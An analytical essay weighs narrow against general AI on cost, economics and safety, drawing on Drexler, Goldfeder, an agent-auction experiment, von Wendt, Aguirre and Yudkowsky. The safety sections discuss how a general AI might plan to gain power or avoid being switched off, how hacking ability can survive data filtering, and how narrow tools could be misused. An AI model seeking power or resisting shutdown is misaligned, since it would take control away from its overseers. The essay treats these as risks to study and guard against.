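A specialist usually costs more to set up and less to run. Suppose one costs \$128,000 to build and \$0.01 per use, while a general model costs nothing to set up and \$0.138 per use. These prices are invented, but their ratio is the one that Bridgewater and Thinking Machines reported for running their fine-tuned model. The specialist pays for itself after $N$ uses:

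$$N = \frac{B}{g - s} = \frac{128{,}000}{0.138 - 0.01} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

The specialist costs $B$ to build and $s$ per use, while the general model costs $g$ per use. A bank with 10 million uses would pay \$228,000 for the specialist and \$1.38 million for the general model. A small clinic with 50,000 uses would pay \$128,500 for the specialist and \$6,900 for the general model.

A better general model can weaken or strengthen the case for building a specialized one. It may do the same work at lower cost, which makes the specialized model harder to justify, but it may also help engineers build the specialized model more cheaply.

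| Situation | Cost to build specialist | General model's price per use | Uses before specialist pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | \$128,000 | \$0.138 | 1,000,000 |
| General model gets cheaper | \$128,000 | \$0.05 | 3,200,000 |
| Specialist gets cheaper to build | \$12,800 | \$0.138 | 100,000 |
| Both | \$12,800 | \$0.05 | 320,000 |

How soon the general model's price falls also matters. At the starting prices, a company with 400,000 uses a year would recover the cost of its specialist model in two and a half years. If the general model's price fell to \$0.05 after the first year, the company would have saved only \$51,200 by then, and recovering the rest would take almost another five years.

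Suppose that prices stay the same but the task changes every two years, perhaps because a government keeps rewriting its tax rules. If the company has to build a new specialist each time, it pays \$136,000 every two years, compared with \$110,400 for the general model, so the specialist always costs more. If engineers can update the old specialist for \$30,000, the company spends \$174,000 over four years instead of \$220,800. The better choice therefore depends more on the cost of adapting the specialist than on how often the task changes.

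Small differences in accuracy can outweigh the specialist's savings. If a mistake costs \$20 and the general model makes one fewer mistake per 100 uses, its extra accuracy is worth 20 cents per use, more than the 12.8 cents the specialist saves. The specialist would then never pay for itself. If the specialist is more accurate by the same margin, it pays for itself after about 390,000 uses.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

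*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how a whole economy might run on many AI systems instead of one, an idea Drexler calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, and one kind of service develops new services. Drexler argues that no single service needs every ability, but that meeting demand for new services requires a general way of adding abilities. A task that no existing service covers would pass to a slower, more expensive system that trains a new service for it. If that failed, an AI research system could try different designs and training methods.

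A service can do a narrow job with very broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which might translate better if it knew history, chemistry and psychology, but would use that knowledge only to translate. It would not include the tools for developing AI. Engineers could therefore test a stable product before releasing it, and use independently built services to check one another's work.

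Drexler opposes the "AGI agent", a single system that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He argues that it would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide. But his proposal still includes general intelligence. He writes that the "C" in his abbreviation CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that a broad set of services that can be extended and work together would itself be general AI. His later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still treats general intelligence as a property that a flexible system of services can have.

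More than four years after Drexler's report, the essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that the report had missed how much the services could share. In the essay's example, automating each task separately costs \$1 trillion, while a general model costs \$999 billion to build once and \$1 billion to adapt to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for a thousand tasks, separate development costs \$1,000 trillion and the general model about \$2 trillion.

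According to the essay, specialized models will probably remain even so, because general models cost more to run. After adapting a general model to a task, a developer would shrink it as far as the task allows. A translation model might become much smaller, while an AI that ran a company might need to stay extremely general.

The saving depends on how much of the learning the tasks share, which the example sets at 99.9 percent. If they shared half, automating a thousand tasks would cost about \$500 trillion, and companies would still have to do it gradually, starting with the most profitable tasks. In the essay's example, many tasks become affordable almost at once after the general model is built. Only a few companies could afford to build such a model, so the economy could have thousands of specialized services that all depend on those few suppliers.

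Drexler's claim that people have little reason to build AGI agents is less convincing than his account of services. Someone who wants money may prefer an agent that looks for ways to earn it unsupervised over a set of services that act only when instructed. Drexler himself lists money-maximizing agents as a particularly difficult problem, and he expects somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it.

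### Specialists that learn quickly

The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that Goldfeder and colleagues propose as the goal of AI research also depends on the ability to add skills. Because the list of possible skills is endless, they would judge AI by how fast it learns a new one rather than by a checklist. To reach this goal, they recommend learning general knowledge from unlabeled data, building models of how the world behaves so that a system can plan, and combining specialized modules. For science and medicine, they want the strongest available specialized systems, with engineers designing how these work together.

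One objection is that most people would call a system generally intelligent if it could quickly learn any important task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect critics to say they are only arguing about a word, and they reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. They think that calling humans general has led researchers to aim at copying humans, which they consider too modest a goal. But researchers can stop using humans as the standard and still call their goal general intelligence.

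Learning quickly is also in tension with being a specialist. Suppose a system with no prior training needs 100,000 labeled photographs to learn to spot faulty welds, while one that has already learned about metal, edges and shadows from other tasks needs 500. The broadly trained system would score higher on a test of learning speed. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that specializing in many tasks requires generic knowledge, so the specialization they recommend comes after much general learning.

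They also accept that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods based on human expertise. As computing power grows, they expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but they think the system itself will still benefit from specializing in proteins. This is plausible for the finished system, particularly if it will run millions of times.

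Measuring how fast a system learns doesn't show what it forgets. One system might learn tax law in a day but lose its knowledge of contracts, while another learns tax law just as fast and retains both. They get the same score, though a law firm would need two copies of the first system to handle both subjects and only one of the second. The proposal also doesn't specify which tasks count as useful, which a developer has to decide before choosing what to specialize in.

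### An auction among AI agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested whether specialists can compete with a generalist in a market. They created a population of AI agents that take turns working on a problem. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

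For example, one agent might bid 2 to find a company's accounts, and another might bid 5 to calculate the answer from them, for a reward of 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 5, so it gains 3. The second pays 5 and receives 10, so it gains 5. Agents can therefore earn money from useful early steps even though only the final answer brings a reward. Between problems, every agent pays rent. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and adds altered copies of the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones.

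On one test, the agents answered financial questions about company filings using four tools. Each specialist could use only one tool. After 30 training problems, the population's score had risen from 45 to 60 percent, compared with 45 percent for a single agent with every tool. Qi and colleagues then put an agent with every tool into the market. Generalists multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth problems, then fell back to one for the rest of training. Groups of specialists grew to roughly five to eight agents.

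Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' instructions changed. The specialists' instructions became more precise about when to act and what evidence to trust, while the generalist accumulated broad advice about many jobs, which was less useful for any single job.

However, all the agents ran on the same unchanged language model and differed only in their instructions, tools and bids, so even the narrowest specialist could read, write and draw on the general model's knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that dividing up work can help a general model, but it does not show that narrow models could replace one.

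The benefit of dividing the work also varied. In mathematics, the market scored 57.0 percent in its best run but only 43.9 on average, while a single unrestricted agent scored 51.9. In AI chip design, where a lower score means less energy and delay, the market scored 39.3 and a single general agent 43.1. A method that engineers had built for this job did worse, at 80.2. So using one general agent or many made much less difference there than using a general model instead of the older specialized method.

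### The case that narrow AI is safer

Generality can also make AI less safe, a risk that the price per use doesn't include. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, Karl von Wendt argues that people should develop powerful narrow AI and not build AGI, at least until someone can prove that it will pursue human goals. He points out that cars can't fly and aircraft can't do the shopping, yet specialized machines have made a world that would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. He expects specialized AI to help cure most diseases and slow climate change, and thinks AlphaFold is worth more to humanity than language models.

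Von Wendt argues that narrow systems are safer because they need to know less. An AI that predicts protein shapes, for example, doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for planning to gain power or avoid being switched off. A general system might make such plans because they help with almost any goal. Von Wendt grants that a superintelligent general AI could do things no network of narrow systems could, and that building all the narrow systems might cost more. He also accepts that a group of them might together form something like an AGI and become uncontrollable.

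Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes this case in more detail in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human. He argues that systems are most dangerous when they are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general and AlphaGo is capable, but none is all three. Aguirre would therefore allow general systems that answer questions without acting by themselves, as well as narrow ones. He calls slower progress against disease "a real cost" of doing without AGI, but argues that people can wait to build it until they know how to do so safely.

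The case for narrow AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose safe general AI is worth 100, narrow AI is worth 60 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If narrow AI can't cause a catastrophe, it is the better choice whenever general AI has more than a 3.6 percent chance of causing one. If narrow AI has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the threshold rises to 4.6 percent. Von Wendt considers catastrophe very likely with a self-improving AGI, so at these values he would choose narrow AI even if it were considerably riskier than he thinks.

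A commenter on von Wendt's essay compares general AI to stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of cell but are also especially likely to become cancerous. The commenter says the body has about 150 million specialized cells for every stem cell. The comparison supports having few general systems and guarding them closely, but not doing without them, since a body without stem cells could not replace its blood.

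### Blue cars and red cars

Von Wendt's plan requires that an AI can have useful abilities without dangerous ones. Yudkowsky argues that separating them is often harder than it sounds. He compares an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things to an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving either takes almost exactly the same skills, so an engineer would have to add something specifically to stop the AI from driving red cars. If that failed, the AI could drive them immediately.

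Yudkowsky doesn't claim that all abilities are this close together. An AI can play tic-tac-toe without being able to do anything dangerous. He treats the cases in between as open questions. One is whether an AI could be a superhuman engineer while knowing little about human psychology. Another is whether an AI that only makes plans for people to carry out is a small step from one that carries out its plans itself.

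Programming and hacking probably require similar skills, since finding a security flaw is a lot like finding any other bug. If a developer removed material about cyberattacks from a general model's training data, the model would probably still have much of its hacking ability. Some of that material might also get past the filter. Either problem makes leaving out one subject a less reliable way to make a general model safe.

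Removing the material could still have some practical value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires ten successive steps and that the removal lowers the model's chance of success at each step from 90 to 80 percent. The chance of completing the attack falls from about 35 to 11 percent. But an attacker may be able to try again. If the developer has published the model's weights, a skilled attacker could also train the model on the missing material.

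The problem is smaller for narrow systems built from scratch, such as AlphaFold, which can't write a computer program. It matters more for specialists made from general models, because training a model to answer tax questions doesn't necessarily remove its ability to hack. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* adds that a flaw in one general model could carry over to specialists throughout the economy.

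### A narrow tool and a person

A system with no dangerous plans of its own can still be dangerous when used by someone who has them. Wei Dai made this point in the discussion of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, where Armstrong had suggested that the most dangerous AI might combine one overwhelming ability with a bare minimum of general intelligence. Wei Dai observed that a purely narrow tool fits that description as soon as a human uses it.

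Armstrong's way of scoring minds shows how much a person could gain from a specialized tool. He multiplied a mind's social, spatial and scientific scores to get its power. A tool that scores 0, 0 and 100 has no power alone, and a person who scores 10 on each scale has a power of 1,000. If the person supplies the general intelligence that the tool lacks and can use its scientific ability in full, the pair scores 10, 10 and 100, which gives a power of 10,000.

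Another participant argued that even an AI that only designs weapons or viruses could kill many people, and that someone who wants to do that would eventually get hold of it. Armstrong replied that a narrow system can try only one approach, while a general one can search through many for the easiest. That is a real difference, but a person with several narrow tools can also search, though more slowly.

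Von Wendt accepts that criminals could use narrow AI to make weapons of mass destruction. He proposes controlling the people who develop and use it, which he calls difficult but probably possible. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful systems to the public, because users can usually remove the safeguards. Such rules would have to cover narrow tools as well as general ones, since a program that designs viruses is dangerous even if it can do nothing else.

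In the same discussion, someone asked whether a narrow AI could protect the world by stopping people from building dangerous AIs. Wei Dai found it hard to imagine such a system that could not also be used as a cyberweapon against another country. He doubted that its makers could keep it from governments or terrorists, and expected an arms race to follow.
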